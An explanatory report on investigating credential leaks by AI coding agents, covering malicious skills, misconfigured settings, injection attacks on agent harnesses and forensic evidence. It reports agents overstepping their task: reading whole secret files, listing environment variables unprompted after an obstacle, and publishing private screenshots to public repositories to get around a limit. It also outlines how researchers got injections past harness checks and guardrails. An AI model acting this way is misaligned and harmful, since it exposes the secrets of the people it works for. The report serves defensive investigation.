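Li and colleagues found far fewer leaks through printed output. In the 48,682 ClawHub skills, they confirmed 22 and estimated that their main review had missed about 125 more. Together, these make up about 0.3% of the skills, compared with 2.1% for the corresponding category in Chen and colleagues' sample. The marketplaces and methods differ. Li and colleagues mainly read code and counted only cases where a real secret value reached the output, whereas Chen and colleagues ran the skills, which also reveals secrets that exist only at run time.

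Li and colleagues' scanner flagged 433 skills with a print statement near signs of a credential, but only 22 printed a real secret. The others printed harmless values such as a credential's name or a partly masked key. An investigator who finds a suspicious print statement should therefore run the code to see what it prints before concluding that it caused the leak.

Both studies count flaws in published packages, not real incidents, and apart from the hardcoded credentials, the secrets that leaked in Chen and colleagues' sandbox were fake. The results show that debug output is a common flaw in skills, but not what share of leaks at companies it causes.

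### Theft that looks like a bug

A malicious skill can produce almost the same trajectory log as a careless one. The weather skill's script sent a user's credential file to an attacker without the model requesting it, so the log might show only a request for a forecast, the call to the skill and the forecast. Test runs did not reliably separate malicious skills from careless ones either, because some skills of each kind leaked credentials both with and without hostile text.

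The secret's destination is usually the best clue to whether a leak was careless or malicious. A carelessly written skill tends to leave the secret in a log or in the context, where the skill's author gains nothing from it. In Chen and colleagues' study, 68 skills sent credentials to attacker-controlled addresses. But some destinations are ambiguous. A careless developer might send a program's whole environment to an error-reporting service, and a network log would then show credentials going to an outside company unrelated to the skill's purpose.

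Concealed code is another clue that a skill is malicious. A skill called bybit-trading contained an encoded command that downloaded a script from an attacker's server. The script imitated a macOS password window and watched the clipboard for keys. Another skill, twitter-openclaw-2, hid its code in a logo. When the agent's built-in browser displayed the image, the code collected cookies and other stored data and sent them out. Neither disguise has an obvious innocent purpose. But only 34 of the 83 malicious skills used encoding or similar disguises, so plainly written code may still be malicious.

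Li and colleagues wanted to study only honest mistakes, so they excluded as malware any skill that showed at least two of eight observable signs. The signs include a built-in destination unrelated to the skill's purpose, access to unrelated credentials, instructions to keep something secret, hidden text, and imitation of a legitimate tool. Requiring two signs is sensible because honest code can show one. Of 315 skills with confirmed flaws in their own code, 13 matched a sign that the researchers could detect automatically, and on closer reading none was malicious.

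A careful thief could avoid these signs by writing the theft as a plausible mistake, such as a debug line that sends too much to a logging service the thief can read. An investigator might then be unable to tell the purpose from the code alone. It could help to examine the publisher's other packages and to find out who controls the logging account and whether anyone used the stolen key. Chen and colleagues' reviewers agreed well on the labels, but the researchers acknowledge that judging intent is subjective, and reviewers who agree about an author's purpose can still be wrong.

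## How do misconfiguration and the agent's own choices expose a credential?

Some credentials leak without prompt injection or a software defect, because someone put the secret where it did not belong or because the agent fetched or published it to finish its task. Evidence of a misplaced secret is mainly in settings files and version history, while evidence of the agent's choice is mainly in its tool calls. The two causes often occur in the same leak.

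### Live keys in shared settings files

Developers usually connect an agent to a tool server by filling in a configuration file with a slot for each credential. The slot can contain either the credential itself or a reference to an environment variable or a secrets manager (a program that stores credentials and releases them on request). The company Hush Security examined around 82,000 of these files in public GitHub repositories and found an apparent credential written directly into 12% of the slots, according to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026).

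Teams often share these files on purpose, as Hush's chief executive points out, so the mistake is putting a credential in the file, not publishing the file. The agent may never have run, so there may be no trajectory log to collect. The main evidence is the commit that added the credential, with its author and date. That date is only the earliest the exposure could have begun, because a developer can commit a file weeks before pushing it to GitHub or making the repository public.

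A secret removed from the current configuration file may still be in an earlier commit. Hush checked up to seven earlier revisions of 7,681 configurations with credentials and found this in 243 of them. Recognising the secrets was also difficult, because 55% had no format that identifies a vendor. An investigator who already knows which credential leaked can instead search the history for its exact value. Hush did not try to log in with the credentials, so some may have been invalid for a long time.

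### Commands saved with their passwords

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most shell commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. According to menow.fr's *Claude Code*, the rule can be a pattern that covers many commands or one exact command. Saving an exact command also saves any password in it as plain text.

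The user may not have typed the password. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asks Claude Code to look at a test database. The agent proposes a command containing the password from the project's configuration, and the developer approves it permanently. A developer who works in security writes on ironPeak that they allowed such requests after glancing at them for half a second, and later found database passwords and API keys in a settings file committed to the repository.

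The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub for this file in early November 2026. It found 104,185 copies, 1,122 of which contained at least one real secret, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Those 1,122 held 1,379 distinct secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud.

The larger total in many headlines, 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, also includes secrets in older versions of the file, a shared settings file that teams commit deliberately, and saved transcripts of agent sessions. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,160 secrets for these additional places, which matches the difference between the totals, although it wrongly presents the 1,122 files as a count of secrets. Someone who searched only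 the current local files would therefore have missed nearly half of the secrets. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* gives a different repository total, 1,105, which seems to cover only repositories whose current local settings file contains a secret.

Secrets seem to build up in the file as a developer approves more commands. Cornelißen reports that about one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. A single file may therefore hold approvals from many months. If someone committed the file several times, the first version containing a rule shows the date by which that rule existed.

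Standard secret scanners miss many of these leaks. Of the 1,122 files, gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. A password in a database command can be an ordinary word, without the prefixes or long random strings that scanners look for. Searching a repository's history for the file by name is more reliable.

A clean GitHub history does not rule out this file either, because developers also publish it by other routes. Lakera's *your ai coding assistant just shipped your api keys* describes copies inside packages on npm, a public registry for JavaScript code. Lakera scanned roughly 46,500 packages and found the file in 428, according to TechTalks. In 30 of those, the file contained live credentials. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 613 secrets from such files in public images on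 Docker Hub, where developers distribute packaged software. One token appeared in 559 versions of a single image, and deleting the file from the project would not have removed the token from any of them.

Apiiro did not test whether the credentials it found worked, though one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. GitGuardian separately checked everything that had reached GitHub between January 2025 and November 7, 2026, including files since removed, and found 31,088 distinct credentials, of which 5,343 worked when it detected them.

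### Where the border with a defect lies

The Claude Code leaks are hard to classify as either misconfiguration or defect because the program saved the commands to a file as designed and had a safeguard meant to keep that file private, but the file still became public.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, argued for misconfiguration on the forum Hacker News. He wrote that nobody should check this file into source control. When Claude Code creates the file, it tells Git to ignore it, so in his view people must have created and committed the exposed copies by hand. He added that Claude Code had never removed secrets from commands because many good tools already did so.

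The files' contents are evidence against part of this. In all of the about 3,000 occurrences that GitGuardian examined, the secret was in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes, so the program almost certainly wrote those rules. This doesn't quite prove that it also created the files, because it could have added the rules to files that someone had already made.

The ignore rule can fail even when nobody created the file by hand. Claude Code adds the rule to a list on the developer's computer, not to the .gitignore file that Git stores with the project. According to Apiiro, the rule therefore doesn't protect a folder that becomes a repository later, a copy of the project on another machine, or a file that someone has already committed.

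In *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*, GitLab, which hosts code repositories, treats the problem as a defect and argues that Claude Code should have added the line to the project's .gitignore itself. Apiiro's comparison of 16 coding agents supports this view, because only Claude Code saved the full command in this way by default. Users had also been reporting the problem since August 2025, so it was already known by November 2026.

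The agent may also have contributed to the publication, since Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of the 1,105 repositories. But the user may have told the agent to commit everything in the folder, and the secret may have been added in a different commit. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) found that commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the rate of public GitHub commits in general, but it also stressed the human factor. The comparison doesn't separate the agent's effect from that of the people and projects that use it.

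The label depends on how the file became public, which can differ from one repository to the next.

| How the file became public | Where an investigator can check | Label that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote the file by hand, or committed it despite a working ignore rule | The developer's ignore list, and the first commit of the file | Misconfiguration |
| Claude Code created the file but did not add the ignore rule | The ignore list, and a test with the same version of the program | Defect in the code |
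| The folder became a repository after Claude Code created the file | File dates on the machine that are older than the repository | Defect in the design |
| Someone copied the project to another machine and committed it there | The ignore lists on both machines, and the author's account of the copy | Defect in the design |
| Git was already tracking the file | Earlier commits | Whichever label fits the first commit |

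Calling the gaps a design defect is a judgement. Anthropic meant the file to stay out of version control, but its protection didn't cover ordinary use such as copying a project to a second laptop. Anthropic's documentation described where the ignore rule is kept, however, and someone who gives that more weight could call the same leaks misconfigurations. Either way, the repository's owner has to replace the keys and add the missing line. If the design is at fault, other projects whose developers used the permanent approval need checking too.

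The version of Claude Code may also matter. GitGuardian's monthly count of these leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and the company does not know why. Apiiro reproduced the saving of secrets with two current models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributes it to Claude Code rather than the models. An investigator should therefore record which version of Claude Code was installed at the time, even if the model has changed since.

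### An agent that read more than it needed

NordLayer, which sells a tool for monitoring how employees use AI, reported an exposure in November 2026. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, it began when a quality assurance engineer made a routine request for a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a GitLab access token in a configuration file. The file also contained production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the entire file and the contents went to an external AI service.

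The assistant later found that a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, so it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords and credentials. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the exposed credentials.

Misconfiguration explains much of what happened in the first 10 sessions. Someone had stored a token the task needed in the same file as secrets it didn't need, and the written instructions directed the assistant to that file. The assistant's own choice also mattered, since it could perhaps have extracted only the line with the token. Moving the token to a separate file would have kept the other secrets out of those sessions.

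That repair would not have prevented the last exposure. The assistant could not find a file, so it listed the environment variables instead, and nothing in TechRadar's account suggests that anyone had asked for them. This exposure was unprompted, but it still depended on someone having left secrets in the environment. Requiring approval for commands that list the environment might have stopped it, if the engineer had read the request.

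The two kinds of exposure should also look different in a trajectory log. For each of the 10 sessions, the log would show the project's instructions and then the agent reading the file they named. For the later session, it would show the agent failing to find the file and then running a much broader command.

Whether the 10 sessions exposed the secrets to an outsider depends on what the company had agreed to send to the AI service. TechRadar doesn't mention anyone obtaining or using the passwords. NordLayer's tool monitors browser and desktop activity, according to TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'*. It can therefore probably show a secret leaving an employee's computer, but not what happened to it afterwards.

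NordLayer described a second incident, in which an employee wanted an assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, a documentation platform, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block access. The employee asked whether a new API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. TechRadar summarized this as the agent bypassing the restriction, but in its own account the employee suggested the workaround. The user's messages matter because an investigator could make the same mistake from a log of tool calls alone.

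### Workarounds that become routine

An agent can also expose confidential material by publishing it to get around a limit. The security company Glow documented large-scale leaks of this kind in a 2026 report called PixelLeak. The agents leaked screenshots rather than credentials, but a key could leak in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* reports that the screenshots showed financial data and unreleased software.

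Developers often attach screenshots to a pull request so that reviewers can see what has changed. People can do this on GitHub's website, but agents usually work through a command-line tool, which doesn't support it for private repositories. Many agents uploaded the images to a public repository and linked to them from the private pull request. The images displayed normally, so reviewers had little reason to ask where they were stored.

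Glow published one agent's stated reasoning. The agent noted that GitHub could not show reviewers an image from a private repository, and it had to keep everything except one web page out of the project's own repository. Creating a public repository for the images met both requirements, but the agent apparently did not consider whether the images should stay private.

This kind of exposure leaves good evidence, but some of it is outside the company's records. The private pull request contains a link to the public image, and the public repository has a creation date and a commit history. But in 93% of cases the public repository was under the developer's username, not the company's account, so an audit of the company's repositories would find the link only if someone looked inside the pull requests.

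The cause can also change as a workaround spreads. In one case, agents turned the public upload into a skill, which many of them then used for every development ticket. The first upload was an agent's own choice, but later agents were following written instructions. If a credential leaked this way, the log of a later run would show the agent reading instructions to publish confidential material and then following them. This would look like prompt injection until someone found out who wrote the skill and why.

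At about a third of the affected companies, developers used gitshot, a command-line tool for attaching screenshots. If a developer chose the tool and it uploaded the images as designed, the leak is better described as misconfiguration than as unprompted exposure.

### Why an unprompted exposure can look like an injection

The log can show an agent leaving its task to fetch a secret and then passing it on, whether or not an injection caused this. NordLayer's assistant listed environment variables because a file was missing, while Claude Code Security Review listed them in the Comment and Control attack because it followed an instruction in a hostile title. An investigator can't identify the cause from the command and its output alone.

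The entries just before the call are more useful. In an unprompted exposure, the agent has often just hit an obstacle. NordLayer's assistant could not find a file, the agents in Glow's report could not attach an image, and the PocketOS agent found mismatched credentials. An investigator can check whether the obstacle was real, for example by confirming that the file was missing from that copy of the project. This check matters because an attacker can write a fake error message that suggests a harmful fix.

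An injection is unlikely if the log contains everything the agent received, including tool results, memory and the hidden parts of web pages, and no request for the secret or the upload appears in it. If the log contains only the names of the files and pages, not finding such a request is very weak evidence against an injection.

Where the secret went can also help identify the cause, because an attacker would need to be able to read it there. NordLayer's assistant put the secrets in its tool output, which an outsider would not normally see. A public repository is harder to interpret because both an attacker and an agent taking a shortcut could use one. In that case, it helps to check whether an outsider would have known where to look, and whether the link also served the user's task, as it did for the reviewers in Glow's report.

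The amount of data taken is a weaker clue, because an agent can collect many secrets without intending theft. NordLayer's assistant took every environment variable when it needed only one token. Disguising the data is more suspicious. Researchers' injections made Copilot encode its output and made Claude Code remove the start of a key. An agent that is only trying to finish a task has less reason to do either, though it might encode a file because a tool requires that format.

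If the same exposure happens in many sessions with different web pages and tickets, the cause is probably something those sessions share, such as the project's instructions, a skill or the agent's memory. In NordLayer's case, the cause was the project's instructions, which the company could read. An attacker can also plant text in any of those places, so an investigator needs to check who last changed them and when.

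## When an injection exploits a defect, which of them is the cause?

Many leaks require both an injection and a software defect. The injected text makes the agent request something it should not, and the defect lets the request succeed. Even with good evidence of both, an investigator may face an argument about which to report as the cause, because vendors, customers and security researchers tend to prefer different answers.

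### Three harnesses that trusted the wrong thing

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee, tested this combination on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He attacked the vendors' own repositories in the configurations they ship by default, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore could not blame a user's misconfiguration. Meged disclosed the findings in late July 2026 and demonstrated the attacks at the Black Hat conference in August.

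In all three products, the harness classified something as safe at one step, and a later step relied on that classification after it was no longer correct.

Anthropic's harness ran 23 checks on a command before approving it. The checks were based on the command's wording and did not cover what another program would do with it. After Anthropic removed shell access, Meged got secrets out through commands that the harness approved automatically because they only read data. His last route used a website that the harness had approved in advance, although anyone can publish there.

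Anthropic patched each flaw and paid a bounty each time. Meged told Help Net Security that he learned from each fix where the boundary had moved and so where to look next, though he said the fixes were not lazy. By his account, the final attack involved no connection to an attacker's server, no writes and no logs. If the installed version already had one of these fixes, an investigator can rule out only the flaw it patched.

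Google's Gemini CLI removed secrets from the environment of the process that ran the agent's commands, but that process could still read them from its parent process. Gemini CLI also failed to enforce a restriction the operator had set. Meged was using the configuration that Google's documentation recommends for automated jobs that handle untrusted text, so an operator who followed Google's advice would still have been exposed.

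OpenAI's Codex ran in two stages that shared a folder. In the first stage, an attacker could get instructions written into a file in that folder. The second stage, which had more privileges, then loaded the file as trusted. OpenAI split the stages into isolated jobs.

Meged concludes that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" and that the real vulnerabilities were in how each harness decided what to trust. A harness might approve a command because it looks safe and then publish the output by default. He considers neither decision wrong on its own, but together they can make a secret public.

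### One advisory, two defects

Google's advisory on Gemini CLI, published on April 24, 2026 and reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), has the maximum severity score of 10.0. It covers two defects, only one of which requires an injection to exploit.

One defect was that Gemini CLI, when run without a person present, automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it. If the folder contained an outsider's proposed changes, a malicious setting could run code on the machine. Novee said this happened before the agent's sandbox started, according to The Hacker News (2026). Because the model did not have to read or obey anything, this attack doesn't fit Meged's description of injection as the delivery mechanism "in every case", but it does support his view that the harness was at fault.

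The other defect was in how Gemini CLI handled the allowlist, the list of commands that an agent may run. In a mode that approves tool calls without asking, Gemini CLI ignored the detailed entries in this list, so a project that had allowed one harmless shell command had in effect allowed every shell command. To exploit this, an attacker needed an injection that made the model request a command the project had not allowed.

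The advisory number alone therefore doesn't identify how a secret leaked. A settings file among the outsider's changes would be evidence of the folder defect. Hostile text in the context, followed by a tool call that the allowlist should have blocked, would be evidence of the allowlist defect. Version 0.39.1 fixed both defects. Google's GitHub Action normally runs the latest version, so the investigator also needs to know which version ran on the day of the leak.

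### The but-for test

A but-for cause is a condition without which the exposure would not have happened. Suppose that in March 2026 a project used Gemini CLI to sort incoming issues, with an allowlist of a few safe commands. A stranger posted an issue telling the agent to read an access token and publish it. The harness did not enforce the allowlist, and the token leaked. The but-for test compares that run with three hypothetical ones.

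| | Defect present: the harness ignores the allowlist | Defect absent: the harness enforces the allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| **Injection present** | The token leaks | The harness refuses the command, and nothing leaks |
| **Injection absent** | The agent sorts the issue, and nothing leaks | The agent sorts the issue, and nothing leaks |

The leak occurs only when the hostile text is present and the list is not enforced. Changing either condition would have prevented it, so both are but-for causes, and the facts here don't determine which one was "the" cause. An investigator who picks one is making a judgement about blame or repair, and should present it as such.

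The other three cells are claims about what would have happened. They need evidence, such as a rerun with one suspected cause removed, and the outcomes could be different.

| When the secret leaks | What follows |
|---|---|
| Only when both are present | Each is a but-for cause |
| Whenever the injection is present, with or without the defect | The injection is a but-for cause and the defect is not |
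| Whenever the defect is present, with or without the injection | The defect is a but-for cause and the injection is not |
| When either is present | Neither is a but-for cause, but each is sufficient |
| In all four cases | Something else caused the leak |

The injection alone may be enough to leak the token if the agent has an approved tool that can read it and another that can post it. A broken allowlist for shell commands is then a real defect, but it made no difference to whether the token leaked.

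GitGuardian describes a flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852, that an attacker could exploit without a prompt injection. A malicious project could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests, and Claude Code sent the user's API key there before asking whether to trust the project. Amazon's coding assistant had a comparable flaw that an attacker could also exploit without an injection. It started any tool server listed in a project's configuration without asking, and the server inherited the developer's live cloud credentials.

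The but-for test is misleading when either cause would have been enough on its own. Suppose a debugging line prints the token to a public log in every run, and in one run a hostile comment also makes the agent post it. Removing either cause still leaves the token public, so the test identifies neither as a cause. The investigator should report that each was sufficient, unless other evidence shows which copy the thief used.

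The result also applies only to the injection that occurred. If the same injection fails against a repaired harness, the defect was necessary for that leak. A different injection might still work, as Meged found after each of Anthropic's patches.

### GitLost and the conditions beyond these two

A leak can have more than two but-for causes. In GitLost, the security company Noma showed that a stranger's issue could make GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run AI agents in a project's automated jobs, publish material from a private repository. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the vulnerable workflow started when someone assigned an issue, and that it could post comments and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The agent posted a private README file as a public comment. The file was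 not a credential, but a credential could leak the same way.

According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agentic workflow gets that access to other repositories only if someone supplies a personal access token that covers them. GitHub also had guardrails that should have blocked the request, but the researchers got past them by adding one word to the issue.

SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) called the case a critical prompt injection vulnerability, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blamed a misconfigured workflow. Both labels identify a but-for cause, because the README would have stayed private if either the hostile issue or the broad token had been absent. The agent's ability to comment in public and the guardrail's failure were also but-for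 causes.

The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. He applied it in *GitHub MCP Exploited* to a very similar attack on GitHub's own MCP server in May 2025, more than a year before GitLost. *GitInject* (2026) applies the term to agents that run in automated jobs, like the three in the Comment and Control attacks.

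### The dispute over the root cause

The argument that injection is the root cause starts from how language models work. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sets it out in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats one as the other. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore warns that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection.

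If that is right, fixing one harness defect leaves the underlying weakness in place, and Meged's repeated success against Anthropic is to be expected. But the same post also supports the case against the harness. It compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its privileges for them. Since the model can always be confused, David C wants developers to rely on ordinary code that limits what the system can do. He cites a rule that a model reading text from someone should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, the agent in GitLost could not have read a private repository while handling a stranger's issue.

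One argument for blaming the harness is that it grants the authority, because it controls whether a model's request becomes a command. Harness code can also be repaired, whereas a finding of "prompt injection" may leave the owner with nothing to fix except one deleted issue. These are good reasons to include the defect in a finding, but weaker grounds for calling the injection incidental, because the attack on the allowlist would have failed without the injection.

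GitGuardian argues that excessive access matters most. It says the injection determines whether an incident starts, while the agent's access determines how much damage follows. This understates the role of access in GitLost, because no private data would have leaked without the broad token. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in emphasizing access, but the point about GitLost holds anyway.

It is hard to decide when access is excessive. An agent that labels issues needs some kind of token, so a leak of that token doesn't prove that the agent should not have had it. The investigator has to compare the access with the task. The GitLost workflow probably didn't need read access to every private repository to answer a public issue, unless its owner meant it to use them.

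### Trigger, enabling condition and expected repair

Much of this disagreement comes from using the word "cause" for different things. A *trigger* is the event that set off the leak. An *enabling condition* was already there, and the trigger would have had no effect without it. Whether someone should have fixed that condition is a separate question, which depends on who controlled it and what they could have known.

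An injection is usually the trigger, but not always. Suppose a hostile issue sits in a project for a month while the harness blocks the request it contains. An update then breaks the block, and the token leaks on the next run. The update is the trigger, and the hostile text is one of the enabling conditions. Investigators should therefore establish when each condition arose before assigning it a role.

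Responsibility for a leak can change even if the mechanism stays the same. In the March 2026 example, the project had set the allowlist as Google advised and had no obvious way of knowing that Gemini CLI ignored it. Google could have been expected to fix the defect, at least after receiving a report. If the same leak had happened in June because the project had deliberately stayed on an old version, the project would share the responsibility.

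Since Google's repair in version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI loads a folder's settings only after someone has declared the folder trusted. If a deployer now does this for a folder of strangers' code without the recommended hardening, the cause of any resulting leak is better described as a misconfiguration, although before the update it would have been a defect.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) offers a starting point for dividing these duties. The forum, an industry body, distinguishes between agent deployers, harness providers, users, and the outside services that agents deal with. It lists isolation, least-privilege access and monitoring among the measures deployers can take. This would make the broad token in GitLost mainly the deployer's responsibility. But GitHub had advertised protection against prompt injection, so a deployer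 could argue that it was reasonable to rely on that protection.

### Why the label depends on who writes it

Vulnerability records tend to name a defect as the cause, because a record usually identifies a product, the affected versions and a fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), which covers the last flaw Meged found in Claude Code, treats the overly broad approval of a website as the vulnerability and the injection as a prerequisite for the attack. Its weakness categories include a permissive allowlist and a covert channel, but not prompt injection. GitLost fits this format badly because, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma says no code change can fix it.

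Records of the same flaw can use different labels. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* calls the website approval a "misconfiguration" in the tool. Anthropic chose and shipped that setting, so if misconfiguration means a deployer's choice, this was a defect. The severity scores also differ. OSV gives 6.0 (medium) under version 4 of the standard scoring system, while Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* gives 9.1 (critical) under version 3.1. Neither score measures how much the flaw contributed to a particular leak.

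Bug bounties also favour single defects, because a vendor pays for one bug and can then treat the matter as closed. Meged thinks the payments were right but give a false signal when a researcher keeps breaking the same part of the design. He preferred Google's description of its repair as an update to the trust model, because it identified the wider problem.

In a negligence case, a court will generally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and separately whether the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The prospect of liability gives a vendor a reason to emphasise the customer's permissions, and the customer a reason to emphasise the vendor's bug. Both may be but-for causes, so an investigator can accept the facts in each account without accepting its conclusion about blame.

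### A finding that names every necessary condition

A useful finding lists each condition necessary for the leak, with responsibility in a separate column. The finding for the March 2026 example could look like this.

| Necessary condition | Role | Who could have been expected to change it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue told the agent to publish a token | Trigger | The attacker, who had no right to post it | Delete the issue after saving a copy; limit whose issues start the agent |
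| Gemini CLI ignored the allowlist | Enabling condition | Google | Install a version that enforces the list |
| The agent's commands could reach the token | Enabling condition | The project, if the task did not need the token; otherwise Google, if its harness was meant to hide it | Narrow the token or move it to a separate job |
| The agent could post in public without review | Enabling condition | The project, if it could have required approval | Hold output for approval |

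The list could go on indefinitely, since the leak also depended on the project using GitHub. A practical limit is to include only conditions that someone could have changed while still getting the work done. Each row needs its own evidence, because proof that the harness did not enforce the allowlist does not explain why the agent requested the forbidden command.

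## Which records can separate the causes, and which cannot?

The records of the service that issued the credential are a good place to start, because they are outside the agent's machine and cover every copy of the credential. They can narrow down when and where it leaked, so the investigator knows which days of network traffic, agent logs and old settings to look for.

### The credential's own history

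An issuer's log can show when someone created a credential, when someone used it, from which network address and for what. The credential must have been exposed between its creation and its first unauthorised use. The log does not show where the thief found it.

A key's creation date is often a poor guide to when it leaked. IT Pro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* describes a survey by Truffle Security of leaked Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys. Among live keys with a known creation date, the median age was 1,831 days, or about five years, and only 25 were less than 30 days old. A five-year-old key can leak today, so the ages alone don't support Truffle's conclusion that almost none of the keys had leaked recently. Replacing keys regularly would narrow the range of possible leak dates, but for about 86% of the leaked keys that Truffle could check,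 the user had no newer key.

The first use of a stolen key can come very soon after the theft. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstrMD, 2026) describes decoy servers with fake AWS keys in their .env files. Thieves took 53 of the keys and tried each one within ten seconds of taking it. But thieves search constantly where these files were placed, and a key in a private chat or a supplier's log might go unused for much longer.

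Heavy use of a leaked key can start long after the first use. In 2024 the security company Permiso published an AWS key on GitHub to see who would take it. According to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*, strangers tried the key within minutes, but about 40 days passed before someone ran more than 75,000 prompts through the account in two days. An owner who noticed only the bill would have dated the leak more than a month too late. The small early calls, in which someone checks what a key can do, are therefore worth finding.

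Those early calls may no longer be on record. By default, AWS keeps an event history for 90 days, and that history leaves out most reads of stored files. Permiso could read the intruders' prompts only because it had turned on a separate log that recorded them.

An outside scanner's alert can sometimes supply a date that internal logs lack. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that GitGuardian warned an xAI employee on March 2 about a key in a public repository. The key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted the company's security team. The alert shows that the key was public by March 2, regardless of what xAI's own logs contain.

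The investigator also needs a list of every place that held a copy of the credential, with the dates when each copy appeared and disappeared. Suppose a developer creates a key on March 1 and puts it in a .env file on March 10. On June 3 the developer installs a skill that can read the file, and on June 20 shares a session transcript containing the key. If the first unexplained login was on June 5, the transcript cannot be the source, but the file or the skill could be.

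Finding a public copy of a key does not prove that the thief used that copy. Truffle's scanners found 43% of the leaked keys more than once, in code repositories, datasets and packaged software. Many were in datasets on Hugging Face, most of which repackage public code for training models. A key in one of these datasets may have been public elsewhere for years, so the dataset's date may not show when the key first leaked.

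One machine can also hold many secrets. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* gives the example of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to several AI companies and can hold a key for each. If one key is misused, it helps to check the others. Misuse of all of them from the same date would suggest that someone got into the machine. If only one was misused, that would make a leak from a separate copy of that key more likely.

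### Canary credentials

If every copy of a secret were different, the issuer's log would show which copy the thief had. A canary credential works this way. It is unique, deliberately planted, and has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it shows that someone saw that copy.

tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, describes a free tool from the company Tracebit that plants canaries in automated jobs on GitHub. It puts fake AWS keys and server login keys in the usual credential files, in environment variables and in the memory of the program that runs the job. If each place has its own canary, the one that someone uses also shows where the thief looked. A canary in an environment variable might have revealed a theft like the Comment and Control attack on Claude Code Security Review, in which the agent listed the variables of running processes.

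A canary alert does not identify the cause, because a prompt-injected agent and a malicious skill can read the same variable. An agent like the one at PocketOS might also find the canary during an ordinary task and try to use it. The source network address will often show whether the attempt came from the company's own machine.

An unused canary is only weak evidence that nobody read it. A thief may recognise the canary, or steal it and never try it. Canaries also have to be in place before the leak.

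### Two million prompts with planted secrets

From July to November 2026, a team led by HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, studied what happens to prompts after they leave a customer's computer. The team sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing canaries, or planted secrets, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*.

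Many customers reach AI models through a router such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many companies that run the models (inference providers). A request may also go through resellers, and each company on the route may be able to read it.

The planted secrets included web addresses, logins and AWS keys. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that the keys were real enough to set off an alert but belonged to an empty account. Each secret went into only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. Any use of a secret therefore showed that someone had obtained the prompt containing it.

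The team found signs that intruders had compromised at least three providers. In the most serious case, they stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, tested some within hours and later made tens of thousands of calls with them. UA.News reports that the intruders looked for stored files and more secrets, tried to activate AI models and added user accounts to keep their access. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that all three providers were unaware of the problem until Dragos told them.

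Some of the stolen secrets came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model read them, so neither a prompt injection nor a model's own choice could have exposed those secrets. Moore concluded that someone was copying the data where requests entered the provider's systems.

Moore looked for leaks at resellers by sending the same request to the same model by different routes and checking which routes' secrets someone later used. Because the model and request were the same, a difference between routes pointed to a company on the route. Under30CEO reports that the team mapped about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system the team could not identify.

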